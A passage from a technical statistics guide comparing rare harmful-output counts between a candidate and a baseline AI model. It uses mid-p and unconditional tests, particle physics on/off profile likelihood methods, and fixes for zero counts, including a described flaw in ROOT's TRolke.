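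The mid-p value does not guarantee a limit on false alarms. With 12 events in total, a 9/3 split against the candidate has a mid-p value of 0.046 and counts as significant, but a split at least that uneven against the candidate occurs 7.3% of the time when the two models have equal rates. At other totals the mid-p test is stricter than it needs to be. With six events, its false-alarm rate is still only 1.6%.

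Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, argue that these errors largely cancel. The total would vary if the experiment were repeated, so they average the coverage over all possible totals, weighting each by its Poisson probability. On that measure, mid-p intervals for a ratio of two Poisson means come very close to their stated coverage. When two models both have a rate of 3 in 10,000, the one-sided mid-p test has a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, compared with 1.5% for the conditional test.

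Unconditional tests take the averaging further and never treat the total as fixed. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's version, the E-test, has three steps:

1. Measure the gap between the counts in units of its estimated standard error. With equal samples this is (x − y)/√(x + y), or 1.73 for three events against none.
2. Estimate the shared rate from the pooled events. Three events in two equal samples give an expected count of 1.5 per sample.
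3. Add up the probabilities, at that shared rate, of all pairs of counts whose standardised gap is at least as large as the observed one.

For the dodder seeds, this gives a two-sided p-value of 0.088, which SciPy's *poisson_means_test* reproduces. The one-sided value is half that, 0.044. The weapons counts would therefore be significant under a one-sided E-test, whereas the conditional test gives 0.125.

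The E-test doesn't strictly guarantee that its false-alarm rate stays within the stated level either, because it treats the estimated shared rate as if it were the true one. In Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's calculations, the false-alarm rate occasionally exceeded that level, but only slightly. For a plain test of equal rates, the E-test needed modestly less data than the conditional test. In one example, detecting a threefold difference with 80% power took 12 units of observation from each source instead of 14.

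An exact unconditional test restores the guarantee. Its p-value is the highest probability, across all possible shared rates, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate the shared rate. The evaluator does have to choose how to rank results from less to more extreme. Ranking them by the standardised gap gives a p-value of 0.049 for the weapons counts, with this maximum at a shared rate of about 2.1 in 10,000. Ranking them by their mid-p values gives 0.065, so the two tests fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold even though both are valid.

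| Method | One-sided p-value for 3 / 0 | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional binomial test | 0.125 | Holds at every total |
| Exact unconditional, ranked by mid-p | 0.065 | Holds on average over totals |
| Mid-p | 0.0625 | Approximate |
| Exact unconditional, ranked by standardised gap | 0.049 | Holds on average over totals |
| E-test | 0.044 | Approximate |

The profile likelihood gives a lower value still, about 0.02.

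The exact unconditional tests get their extra power from experiments with very few events. When two equally harmful models produce three events between them, all three come from the candidate one time in eight. A test that flags every such result has a 12.5% false-alarm rate among experiments with three events. Its overall false-alarm rate stays below 5% because it never flags experiments with zero, one or two events.

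Defenders of the conditional test object to this trade-off. They argue that the total number of events gives almost no information about which model is worse, so an evaluator who has seen three events should compare their split between the models with the splits in other three-event experiments, and ignore experiments that produced none. Critics reply that evaluators fix the number of outputs in advance and leave the number of events to chance, and that a developer who runs many such tests will experience the false-alarm rate over all of them.

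The reply is reasonable, but it depends on which experiments go into the average. Cousins and colleagues exclude experiments with no events in either count, because an experimenter who saw no events would make no statement about the ratio. This exclusion matters a great deal for rare harms. If both models have a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, 82% of experiments with 10,000 outputs from each model will show no events, and including them makes any test look cautious.

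With a more powerful test, an evaluator can lose a significant result by collecting another observation that supports it. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, describe an exact unconditional test that gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0496 when comparing 5 successes in 9 trials with 7 in 7. Adding one more trial to the second group raises the p-value to 0.0510 if the trial is a success and to 0.172 if it is a failure. The conditional test's power can also fall slightly when a sample grows.

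Fay and Hunsberger recommend the conditional test when speed matters and the exact unconditional test ranked by mid-p values when power matters more. They accept plain mid-p values when a strict guarantee isn't vital. They also note that plain mid-p values often approximate the unconditional result well, as happens here in the weapons category.

For a release decision, the choice of test should depend on which mistake is worse. The conditional test strictly limits false alarms, so the candidate is less likely to be wrongly judged more harmful, but a developer worried about releasing a more harmful model may reasonably prefer a test that misses fewer real increases. The evaluator has to choose before seeing the counts, because a result like 3/0 can pass or fail depending on the test. For self-harm, the choice makes no practical difference, because the one-sided p-values are all small (0.004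 from the conditional test, 0.002 from mid-p and 0.001 from the E-test).

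## How particle physics handles a background known only from counts

To find out whether a star emits gamma rays, an astronomer points a telescope at it and counts events. Some of those events come from the surrounding sky, so the astronomer also points the telescope at a nearby empty patch and counts again. Astronomers call this the on/off problem, because the telescope is on the source for one count and off it for the other.

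Particle physicists face the same problem when they look for a new particle. They count collisions in a signal region, where the particle would appear, and in a control region, where it wouldn't. They use the control count to estimate how many ordinary events to expect in the signal region, but that count also varies by chance.

An evaluator with one count from a candidate model and another from a baseline model has the same kind of data as a physicist who knows the background only from counts. The conditional binomial test gives a p-value and bounds on the rate ratio. Physicists usually want to estimate the excess number of events, with an interval that allows for the uncertain background, and their standard tool for this is the profile likelihood.

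### The on/off model

Rolke, López and Conrad, in *Limits and Confidence Intervals in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, treat the two counts as independent Poisson variables:

$$x\sim\text{Poisson}(\mu+b),\qquad y\sim\text{Poisson}(\tau b).$$

Here b is the background expected in the signal region, μ is the excess and τ is the size of the control region relative to the signal region. The joint probability of the two counts is

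$$L(\mu,b)=\frac{(\mu+b)^{x}e^{-(\mu+b)}}{x!}\cdot\frac{(\tau b)^{y}e^{-\tau b}}{y!}.$$

Once the counts are observed, x and y are fixed and only μ and b are unknown. Statisticians then call L the likelihood, and it is higher for values of μ and b that make the observed counts more probable. The best-fitting values reproduce both counts exactly, with a background of y/τ and an excess of x − y/τ.

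The background is a nuisance parameter. The profile likelihood refits it for each possible excess μ, using the background that makes the observed counts most likely given that μ. Fixing the background at y/τ would ignore the chance variation in y.

### Fitting the background for each excess

For a fixed μ, the best-fitting background is the value of b at which the likelihood peaks. Rolke and López, in *Confidence Intervals and Upper Bounds for Small Signals*, find it by differentiating the logarithm of L with respect to b and setting the result to zero:

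$$\frac{x}{\mu+b}+\frac{y}{b}=1+\tau.$$

Multiplying through by b(μ + b) gives a quadratic equation in b. When both counts are above zero, its larger root is the solution:

$$b_\mu=\frac{x+y-(1+\tau)\mu+\sqrt{\left[x+y-(1+\tau)\mu\right]^2+4(1+\tau)y\mu}}{2(1+\tau)}.$$

The next step is to divide the likelihood at μ and b_μ by the highest likelihood that any pair of values can reach. This ratio is 1 at the best-fitting excess and smaller everywhere else. Physicists work with −2 times its logarithm, which is

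$$t(\mu)=2\left[x\ln\frac{x}{\mu+b_\mu}+y\ln\frac{y}{\tau b_\mu}+\mu+(1+\tau)b_\mu-x-y\right].$$

This curve is zero at the best-fitting excess and rises on both sides. The 95% interval contains every μ where t is at most 3.84.

The threshold of 3.84 is 1.96 squared. With large counts, the curve is close to a parabola whose height is the square of the number of standard errors from the best fit, so it reaches 3.84 at about 1.96 standard errors. Wilks's theorem, from 1938, gives the same threshold for a wide class of models, but only as the amount of data grows. For a 90% interval, the threshold is 2.71.

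### A physics example

Rolke and colleagues illustrate the method with 8 events in the signal region, 15 in the control region and τ = 5. The estimated background is 3 and the estimated excess is 5. The formulas above give these values:

| Excess (μ) | Best-fitting background | Expected signal-region count | Expected control count | Height of curve, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.83 | 3.8 | 19.2 | 4.42 |
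| 0.28 | 3.74 | 4.0 | 18.7 | 3.84 |
| 1 | 3.54 | 4.5 | 17.7 | 2.58 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 10.9 | 14.3 | 0.86 |
| 12.02 | 2.75 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 3.84 |

The 95% interval for the excess runs from 0.28 to 12.02. In the top row, where the excess is zero, background alone has to account for all the events. The fit raises the background from 3 to 3.83 to get closer to the 8 events in the signal region, but a much higher background would predict far more than 15 events in the control region. The curve is still at 4.42, which is too high for the interval to include zero.

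If the physicist knew that the background was exactly 3, the same threshold would give an interval of 0.66 to 11.89. Uncertainty about the background therefore widens the interval more at the lower end, which the physicist uses to decide whether there is any excess.

Physicists used this method long before they called it the profile likelihood. MINUIT, a fitting program from the 1970s, finds the same interval with a routine called MINOS. Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, traces physicists' use of the name to a talk that Rolke, a statistician, gave at Fermilab in 2000.

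### The fraud category

In the fraud category, the candidate had 42 events and the baseline had 30, with τ = 1. The estimated excess is 12 events per 10,000 outputs, and the curve reaches 3.84 at −4.6 and 29.0. The normal approximation gave −4.6 to 28.6, so the two methods almost agree when both counts are this large.

Testing for equal rates needs only the height of the curve at μ = 0. The best-fitting background there is the pooled estimate (x + y)/(1 + τ), which is 36 for fraud. Babenov and Satunin (2026), in *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis*, give the resulting formula, which gamma-ray astronomers know as the Li–Ma statistic after a 1983 paper:

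$$t(0)=2\left[x\ln\frac{(1+\tau)\,x}{x+y}+y\ln\frac{(1+\tau)\,y}{\tau\,(x+y)}\right].$$

For fraud, this comes to 2.01. Its square root, 1.42, is the distance from equality in standard errors and gives a one-sided p-value of 0.078, compared with 0.097 from the conditional binomial test.

An evaluator who treated the baseline's 30 events as an exact background would get a much stronger result, with the curve at 4.26 and a one-sided p-value of 0.02. The candidate would appear significantly worse only because the calculation ignored the chance variation in the baseline's count.

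Physicists have tested the large-sample approximation at stricter thresholds than evaluators use. By convention, they claim a discovery only at five standard errors, a one-sided p-value of about 3 in 10 million. Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues (2010), in *Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics*, compared the approximation with simulated on/off experiments. It was accurate beyond five standard errors with a background of 20, and up to about three with a background of 2. The fraud counts are well within that range.

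### Coverage at low counts

Wilks's theorem gives no guarantee for small samples, so coverage must be calculated case by case. Rolke (2015), in *A Comparison of Limit Setting Methods for the On-Off Problem*, did this for twelve methods. For each pair of true background and true excess, Rolke added up the probabilities of all the counts whose intervals contained the true excess, which gave the exact coverage without simulation error. Rolke then searched for the pair with the lowest coverage, with true backgrounds from 0.5 to 10 and true excesses from 0 to 20.

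The profile method in this study includes some ad hoc adjustments, mainly for signal counts below the estimated background and for counts of zero. Its worst coverage was as follows:

| Exposure ratio (τ) | Nominal 90% | Nominal 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.8% | 92.6% |
| 1 | 87.7% | 93.1% |
| 2 | 85.6% | 93.3% |

For equal samples, a nominal 95% interval therefore misses the true excess at most 6.9% of the time within this range, instead of the intended 5%. Most of the other methods did no better. At a nominal 90% with τ = 1, coverage fell to 86.9% for a Bayesian interval with flat priors and to 81.3% for one with Jeffreys priors on both unknowns. The worst method, which averaged limits over possible backgrounds, had coverage as low as 28.8%.

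Rolke recommends the adjusted profile method and Bayesian intervals with a flat prior on the excess, because both give short intervals with acceptable coverage. Rolke helped devise the profile method's adjustments, but anyone can repeat the exact calculations. Cousins also finds that the profile likelihood performs surprisingly well in many Poisson problems, but warns that nothing guarantees its coverage in small samples.

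The smallest background that Rolke examined was 0.5, which corresponds to a harm rate of 1 in 20,000 with 10,000 candidate outputs. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 outputs would have a background of 0.1, so an evaluator would need at least 50,000 candidate outputs to bring it into Rolke's range. Rolke also considered only excesses of zero or more, so the figures don't cover a candidate that is safer than its baseline.

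Babenov and Satunin simulated 100,000 on/off experiments without any signal at each background from 0 to 20, with τ = 5, and counted how often a one-sided 5% test reported a signal. The Li–Ma test's false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% for backgrounds above 2.5 but was too high at some backgrounds below 0.5. Adding up the Poisson probabilities for a background of 0.2 gives a false-alarm rate of about 7%. They also found that the rate fluctuated considerably when τ was near 1, even with a background of 10.

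### Feldman-Cousins and CLs

Physicists have two other common methods for small signals, both designed for a background that is already known. Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins published theirs in 1998, in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*. It replaces the large-sample threshold with exact Poisson probabilities:

1. Choose a possible excess μ. For every count x that could occur, divide its probability under μ by its probability under the best-fitting excess that isn't negative.
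2. Accept counts in order, starting with the highest ratio, until their total probability under μ reaches 95%.
3. Repeat for other values of μ. The interval contains every μ for which the observed count was among those accepted.

The result is an upper limit when the count is low and a two-sided interval when it is high, so the physicist doesn't have to choose between them after seeing the data. Pagano (2026), in *Silent coverage failures in rare-event searches and a degeneracy index*, notes that the coverage holds at any sample size if the model is right.

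That guarantee doesn't hold when the background is uncertain. Rolke and López found that Feldman-Cousins intervals fell short of their stated coverage when the background was estimated from a control count. Rolke later tried several ways of accounting for this uncertainty. One used the profile likelihood, and its coverage at a nominal 90% fell as low as 83.4% for equal samples.

The method can also give a tighter limit to an experiment with more background. Rolke and López give the example of two experiments that both observe no events. The 90% upper limit on the signal is 1.94 when the known background is 0.5, but 1.33 when it is 1.5. The second limit is tighter only because the count happened to fall further below the expected background.

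CLs, the other method, avoids this. It divides the probability of a count as low as the observed one, given signal plus background, by the same probability given background alone:

$$\text{CL}_s=\frac{P(X\le x\mid \mu+b)}{P(X\le x\mid b)}.$$

The 95% upper limit is the value of μ at which this ratio falls to 0.05. When x is zero, the ratio is e^(−μ), so the limit is 3.0 events for any background, the same as the rule of three gives.

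*Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) works through a case with 3 observed events and a background of 3.4. The 95% upper limit on the signal is 4.35 without the CLs division and 5.21 with it. CLs is designed to be cautious about ruling out signals that the experiment could barely have detected. Cousins writes that ATLAS and CMS, two large experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, adopted it for most of their upper limits in 2010.

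CLs gives only an upper limit, so it is of little use for finding out whether a candidate is worse. Feldman-Cousins can give a lower limit, but its usual form requires a known background, and an evaluator has only the baseline's count.

### Translating the parts to an evaluation

| On/off experiment | Model evaluation |
|---|---|
| Signal-region count, x | Candidate's events |
| Control-region count, y | Baseline's events |
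| Relative size of the control region, τ | Baseline outputs divided by candidate outputs |
| Background, b | Events expected from the candidate if its rate equalled the baseline's |
| Signal, μ | Candidate's expected events minus the background |
| Detection efficiency | Share of harmful outputs that the judge catches |

The counts carry over directly to a model evaluation. The exposure ratio is often easier to establish there than in physics, because the evaluator decides how many outputs each model produces. Physicists may have to estimate the ratio, and an evaluator would also have to if the two samples differed in more than size.

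Physicists also have to decide how large to make the control region. Rolke and López note that a larger region contains more events, but its background is more likely to differ because it extends farther from the signal region. An evaluator with a zero-count category might be tempted to enlarge the baseline in a similar way, by pooling it with older models or adding prompts from another test set. Running the same baseline more often on the same prompts is closer to how physicists simulate the background. Rolke and López use the same equations for that case, with τ as the number of simulation runs.

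Background means different things in particle physics and in model comparison. In a physics experiment, background events occur in the signal region, mixed with any events from the new particle. A candidate model replaces the baseline, so none of its outputs come from the baseline. Its 42 fraud events therefore can't be divided into 30 background events and 12 new ones. The 30 is only an estimate of how many fraud events the baseline would have produced in the same number of outputs.

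Rolke and colleagues extend their model to a detector that catches only a fraction e of signal events, called its efficiency, so the expected count in the signal region is eμ + b. The background needs no correction because the counts in both regions include only the background events that were detected. In an evaluation, a judge that misses harmful outputs lowers both models' counts. If the true counts were 42 and 30 and the judge caught 80% of each, it would record about 34 and 24. The difference would shrink from 12 to about 10, while the ratio would stay at 1.4. If the judge instead caught every harmful output but added ten false positives to each count, the difference would stay at 12 and the ratio would fall to 1.3.

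### When the candidate is safer

A new particle can only add events to the signal region, so physicists usually require μ to be zero or more. If the signal region has fewer events than the background predicts, they attribute the shortfall to chance or a mistake in the background model. For 2 signal events, 15 control events and τ = 5, the estimated excess is −1. Rolke and colleagues set the lower limit to zero and offer two upper limits. Measuring the rise of the curve from its minimum at −1 gives 3.35, and measuring it from μ = 0 gives 3.6.

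This restriction is wrong for an evaluation because a candidate can be safer than its baseline. In the harassment category, the candidate had no events and the baseline had five. If μ has to be at least zero, the curve starts from zero and reaches 3.84 at μ = 1.9, before any adjustment for the zero count. The evaluator would report an increase of between 0 and 1.9 events per 10,000, with no sign that the candidate might have improved. The test that Cowan and colleagues recommend for discovering a positive signal cannot show an improvement either. Its statistic is zero whenever the estimated excess is negative, so it is the same for five baseline events and no candidate events as for five of each.

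If μ can be negative, the interval for harassment runs from −10.7 to −1.5, which overstates the evidence for an improvement. The two-sided p-value from the curve is 0.0085, while the exact conditional test gave 0.063. The large-sample approximation is unreliable when either count is zero.

Physicists already have a version of the method for effects that can go in either direction. Cowan and colleagues use the unrestricted curve for experiments such as those on neutrino oscillation, in which neutrinos change from one type to another and the number of detected events can rise or fall. This version is also appropriate for comparing two models.

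### Measuring a ratio instead of an excess

Physicists have good reason to measure the excess because, in Pagano's example of a search for dark matter, the signal is proportional to how strongly dark-matter particles interact with ordinary matter. An excess of 12 fraud events per 10,000 outputs has no such fixed meaning, because it depends on how difficult the prompts are. If ordinary users' prompts led to a tenth as many fraud events from each model, the excess would fall to 1.2 per 10,000, but the ratio would still be 1.4. The ratio would change only if the easier prompts reduced one model's fraud rate by a larger factor than the other's, which is quite possible.

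The profile likelihood works for the ratio as well. If the candidate's harm rate is R times the baseline's, its count has a mean of Rb, and the best-fitting background is

$$b_R=\frac{x+y}{R+\tau}.$$

With this background, the expected total always equals the observed total, and the height of the curve depends only on how the events split between the models. The conditional binomial test uses the same split, but with exact probabilities instead of the 3.84 threshold.

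| Category | Profile-likelihood interval for the ratio | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud (42 / 30) | 0.88 to 2.26 | 0.86 to 2.3 |
| Harassment (0 / 5) | 0 to 0.47 | 0 to 1.09 |

For fraud, the two intervals are almost the same. For harassment, an evaluator using the profile likelihood would claim that the candidate's rate is less than half the baseline's, although the exact interval includes equal rates. Cousins and colleagues warn that the conditions for the large-sample theory do not hold when all the events fall on one side.

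Evaluators may still prefer the difference in some cases, because it gives the number of additional harmful outputs to expect from a given number of similar prompts. A developer needs that number to estimate total harm.

### Use in AI evaluation

No published AI evaluation appears to have used the on/off profile likelihood. The nearest methods come from other areas of statistics. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses exact Clopper-Pearson intervals for one model's probability of harmful output, and notes that the lower bound is often zero when that probability is small. Within physics, *VERaiPHY* (2026) defines Feldman-Cousins intervals and coverage, but it is about validating AI tools for physics research.

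Work on comparing two language models has concentrated on paired differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises evaluators to compare two models question by question instead of by overall score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the software package *evalstats*, also favours intervals for paired differences, because pairing cancels variation that both models share. The package reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15.

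The on/off model compares two counts without pairing their events. A telescope's two counts come from different patches of sky, so no event in one has a counterpart in the other. When two language models answer the same prompts, the evaluator also knows which prompts made both models fail, but the on/off model does not use that information.

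## The profile likelihood when the baseline count is zero

When the baseline has no events, the profile likelihood still gives an interval but understates the uncertainty in the background. In the weapons category, where the model had three events and the baseline had none, the 95% interval for the excess is entirely above zero, although the exact two-sided p-value is 0.25.

### Setting the baseline count to zero

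With y = 0, the on/off likelihood becomes

$$L(\mu,b)=\frac{(\mu+b)^{x}e^{-(\mu+b)}}{x!}\cdot e^{-\tau b}.$$

The last factor is the probability that the baseline shows no events. It falls steadily as b rises from zero, so the fitted b is above zero only if the candidate has more events than the tested excess can account for.

For a fixed excess μ, the slope of the log-likelihood in b is x/(μ + b) − (1 + τ). It is zero at b = x/(1 + τ) − μ. If μ is larger than x/(1 + τ), that value is negative, which a background can't be, and the likelihood is then highest at b = 0. The best-fitting background is therefore

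$$b_\mu=\max\left(0,\ \frac{x}{1+\tau}-\mu\right).$$

In the self-harm category, with eight candidate events and equal samples, an excess of zero gives a background of 4, which divides the eight events evenly between the models. An excess of 3 gives a background of 1, and any excess of 4 or more gives a background of zero.

Putting this background into the formula for the height of the curve gives two cases:

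$$t(\mu)=\begin{cases}2x\ln(1+\tau)-2\tau\mu & \text{if } \mu<\dfrac{x}{1+\tau},\\[2ex] 2\left[x\ln\dfrac{x}{\mu}+\mu-x\right] & \text{if } \mu\ge\dfrac{x}{1+\tau}.\end{cases}$$

The curve is a straight line for small excesses and bends only after the fitted background reaches zero. X-ray astronomers use the same two formulas. HEASARC, NASA's archive centre for high-energy astronomy, gives them in its manual for the spectrum-fitting program XSPEC and warns that weak sources with few background counts can produce an obviously wrong fit. HEASARC suggests merging energy bins until each contains enough background counts. Merging harm categories in a model evaluation would be equivalent, but it would hide the changes the categories are meant to reveal.

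### The upper limit ignores the size of the baseline sample

The best-fitting excess is x, so the upper limit always lies on the curved part, where the formula doesn't contain τ and is the same as for a single Poisson count with no background. For self-harm, the 95% upper limit is 14.9 events per 10,000 outputs, whether the baseline had zero events in 10,000 outputs or in a million.

In the tables that Rolke and López published in 2001, the 90% upper limit for eight signal events and no control events is 13.59, whether the control region is the same size as the signal region or twice as large.

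They also noticed that their limits could be lower than those of Feldman and Cousins. For one signal event and no control events, they obtained a 90% upper limit of 3.65, while the Feldman-Cousins limit for a background known to be zero is 4.36. The gap comes from using the large-sample threshold in place of exact Poisson probabilities. They attributed it to the possibility that the one event is background, since a control count of zero doesn't prove that the background is zero. That possibility is real, but it can't explain the gap, because the likelihood method would give 3.65 even if the background were known to be zero.

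The lower limit does depend on τ when it falls on the straight part of the curve, where it equals (x ln(1 + τ) − 1.92)/τ, with 1.92 being half of 3.84. With equal sample sizes, this formula applies up to nine candidate events. With ten or more, both ends of the interval are the same as if the evaluator had assumed a perfectly harmless baseline.

### Why the curve overstates the evidence

The height of the curve at μ = 0 measures the evidence against equal rates. With no baseline events, it is

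$$t(0)=2x\ln(1+\tau).$$

The exact one-sided p-value for the same counts is (1 + τ)^(−x), so t(0) equals −2 ln p. The curve therefore contains the right information, and an evaluator could recover the exact p-value as e^(−t(0)/2). The error comes from the usual large-sample reading, which treats the square root of t(0) as a number of standard errors and looks it up in the normal distribution. With equal samples, the two readings compare as follows:

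| Candidate events, with no baseline events | t(0) | One-sided p-value, large-sample reading | Exact one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.77 | 0.048 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4.16 | 0.021 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 5.55 | 0.009 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 6.93 | 0.004 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 8.32 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 11.09 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |

On the large-sample reading, two events against none are significant at the one-sided 5% level. The exact test requires five.

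The ratio of the exact p-value to the approximate one also grows as the evidence gets stronger. The tail of the normal distribution beyond r standard errors is always smaller than e^(−r²/2)/(2.5r), and e^(−r²/2) is the exact p-value here, so the exact p-value is more than 2.5r times the approximate one. The factor is 6 for weapons and 9 for self-harm. More candidate events don't fix the problem while the baseline count stays at zero.

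A larger baseline sample doesn't solve the problem either. If the baseline has six times as many outputs as the candidate and no events, a single candidate event makes t(0) equal to 2 ln 7, or 3.89. This exceeds 3.84, so one event is enough for the 95% interval to exclude zero. Yet if the rates were equal, a single event would come from the candidate one time in seven.

Wilks's theorem, which supplies the threshold of 3.84, assumes that the estimates scatter roughly normally on both sides of the true values. A background estimate of zero is at the lower edge of its range. Rolke notes that the theorem's conditions fail for a test of zero signal, even when the counts are large, because physicists don't allow the signal to be negative. An evaluator can avoid that problem by allowing a negative excess, but the background still can't go below zero.

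### What happens in the three zero-count categories

For weapons, the 95% interval for the excess runs from 0.16 to 7.8 events per 10,000, so an evaluator relying on it would report that the candidate is worse. Suppose that both models have a true harm rate of 1.8 per 10,000. Summing the Poisson probabilities shows that the interval would wrongly indicate a worse candidate in 4.8% of experiments, although the allowed error rate is 2.5%. Most of these errors occur when the baseline has no events and the candidate has three or more.

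For self-harm, the profile likelihood interval for the excess runs from 3.6 to 14.9. The lower end is too high, because the excess can't be larger than the candidate's expected count. The exact lower limit on that count is 3.45, and subtracting an uncertain background should lower it.

The rate ratio shows the error most clearly. With y = 0, the curve for the ratio R is 2x ln(1 + τ/R), and setting it equal to 3.84 gives the lower limit

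$$R_{\text{low}}=\frac{\tau}{6.83^{1/x}-1}.$$

The exact lower bound has the same form, with 40 in place of 6.83. The 40 corresponds to a 2.5% allowance for error, and 6.83, which is e^1.92, corresponds to 14.6%. For self-harm, the profile likelihood therefore gives a lower limit of 3.7 for the ratio of the candidate's rate to the baseline's, while the exact bound is 1.7. If the true ratio were 3.7, all eight events would come from the candidate 14.6% of the time, which is far too often for a 95% interval to exclude ratios just below 3.7. For weapons, the profile likelihood limit is 1.1 and the exact bound is 0.41.

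In the extremism category, where both counts are zero, the curve is 2μ for a positive excess. It reaches 3.84 at 1.9 events per 10,000, well below the rule of three's upper bound of 3. A candidate with an expected count of 1.9 would produce no events in about 15% of samples. If the evaluator allows a negative excess, the interval runs from −1.9 to 1.9. The separate limits on the two models' rates justify only the wider range of −3.7 to 3.7.

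### Repairing the limits by extrapolation

Rolke and colleagues replace the limits at a count of zero with values extrapolated from counts of 1 and 2. They justify this by observing that the limits change almost linearly as either count changes. If L(x, y) is a limit for x candidate events and y baseline events, the repaired limit for a clean baseline is

$$L(x,0)=2L(x,1)-L(x,2).$$

For self-harm, the evaluator first computes the ordinary 95% intervals for the excess as if the baseline had produced one or two events. The interval is 1.60 to 14.07 with one event and 0.01 to 13.24 with two. Extrapolating both ends to zero events gives a repaired interval of 3.2 to 14.9.

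If both counts are zero, the extrapolation has to cover both counts at once. The upper limits L(1, 1), L(2, 1) and L(1, 2), with candidate events listed first, define a plane, and extending it to (0, 0) gives an upper limit of 3L(1, 1) − L(2, 1) − L(1, 2).

| Category | Unadjusted 95% interval for the excess | Repaired interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm (8 / 0) | 3.6 to 14.9 | 3.2 to 14.9 |
| Weapons (3 / 0) | 0.16 to 7.8 | 0 to 7.8 |
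| Extremism (0 / 0) | 0 to 1.9 | 0 to 2.7 |

All these intervals follow the physicists' rule that the excess can't be negative. Under that rule, with equal samples and no baseline events, a repaired interval first excludes zero when the model has six events. The exact two-sided test first rejects equal rates at the same count. The interval's lower limit at six events is only 0.17.

For self-harm, the small change from 3.6 to 3.2 matters. Suppose the true background is 1. If the true excess were 3.6, 3.5% of experiments would have both zero baseline events and eight or more candidate events. At an excess of 3.2, that figure falls to 2.4%, just within the 2.5% allowance.

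The repair prevents the worst failures of coverage. Rolke and colleagues report that without it, a nominal 90% interval can contain the true signal less than 68% of the time. For example, suppose the background is negligible and the true excess is 1.36 events. Both counts are zero in 26% of experiments, and the unadjusted 90% upper limit is then 1.35, just below the true excess. In another 5% of experiments, the candidate has four or more events and the lower limit is above the true excess. The interval therefore contains the true excess 69% of the time.

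The repair also makes false alarms much rarer. In the example where both models have a rate of 1.8 in 10,000, the share of experiments that wrongly indicate that the candidate is worse falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. This is well below the intended 2.5%, so the repaired interval misses more real increases.

The adjustments have no deeper theory behind them. Rolke and colleagues call them rather ad hoc, and defend them by saying that they widen the limits and give good coverage. The 0/0 limit is still somewhat low, because a candidate with an excess just above 2.7 events and a negligible background gives no events in about 7% of samples.

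A more serious problem for model evaluation is that the agreement with the exact test depends on setting negative limits to zero. An evaluator who wants to detect improvements has to allow a negative excess. For four candidate events, the unrestricted lower limits are −1.42 with one baseline event and −3.10 with two. Extrapolating from these gives +0.26 with no baseline events, so the repaired interval excludes zero even though the exact two-sided p-value is 0.125. In the harassment category, with no candidate events and five baseline events, the same calculation gives an upper limit of −1.0. The evaluator would report an improvement, although the exact two-sided p-value of 0.063 is not significant.

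An evaluator can therefore use the repair to show that a candidate is worse, if they accept that the interval can never show that it is better. The exact bounds on the rate ratio are safer when the interval must be able to show either result.

### Using TRolke

Physicists can compute these intervals with TRolke, a component of ROOT, the data-analysis software developed at CERN. *Limits, discovery and cut optimization for a Poisson process* (Lundberg, Conrad and colleagues, 2009) describes TRolke's second version, which handles seven combinations of uncertain background and uncertain detection efficiency and computes each limit in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

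To compare two models, an evaluator would choose the option for a Poisson background and a known efficiency, and set the efficiency to 1. The exposure ratio, tau, has to be baseline outputs divided by candidate outputs, because the code estimates the background as y/tau. If the baseline sample is five times as large as the candidate's, tau is 5. In the comments in *TRolke.cxx*, Conrad (2004) calls tau the ratio between the signal and background regions, which could suggest the inverse.

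More importantly, TRolke doesn't repair the interval when only the baseline count is zero. Its code has a step that extrapolates from baseline counts of 1 and 2, but that step is only for options without a Poisson background. Under those options, an earlier line replaces a background of zero with 0.00001, so the step never runs. For the weapons counts, the code therefore produces the unadjusted interval of 0.16 to 7.8.

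The same fault affects TRolke's function for hypothesis tests, which searches for the smallest signal count whose lower limit is above zero. With samples of equal size and no baseline events, the code gives a threshold of three events at 95% confidence, while the repaired method requires six. At 90%, TRolke's default, the code's threshold is two.

ROOT now labels TRolke as legacy code that will receive no bug fixes. An evaluator can work around the problem by running TRolke with baseline counts of 1 and 2 and extrapolating by hand.

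### A correction for small counts that fails at zero

Statisticians have also developed a more accurate version of the large-sample approximation. Canonero and Cowan (2026), in *Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty*, apply it to the on/off problem. Their starting point is r, the square root of t(0), with a negative sign if the candidate has fewer events than the estimated background. The corrected value is

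$$r^{*}=r+\frac{1}{r}\ln\left|\frac{u}{r}\right|,\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{xy}{x+y}}\;\ln\frac{\tau x}{y}.$$

The evaluator then looks up r* in the normal distribution. With large counts, u is close to r, so the logarithm and the correction are both close to zero. For fraud, with 42 events against 30, r is 1.418 and u is 1.408, so the correction only raises the one-sided p-value from 0.078 to 0.079.

The correction has more effect when counts are small. For eight candidate events and one baseline event, it lowers the statistic from r = 2.49 to r* = 2.39 and raises the one-sided p-value from 0.0064 to 0.0083. The corrected p-value is still below the mid-p value of 0.011 and the exact conditional p-value of 0.020.

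Part of that gap comes from using a smooth curve for whole-number counts. Canonero and Cowan explain that, for a single Poisson count, a smooth approximation estimates the mid-p value. If the background is known, they recover the ordinary p-value by subtracting half an event from the observed count before the calculation. With two uncertain counts, that shift is not unique, because a result can become more extreme through a higher candidate count or a lower baseline count.

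The corrected formula was checked against simulated experiments, including some with a true background of 1 and equal samples. For results strong enough to suggest a discovery, it matched the simulations more closely than the uncorrected formula did, especially when both expected counts were small.

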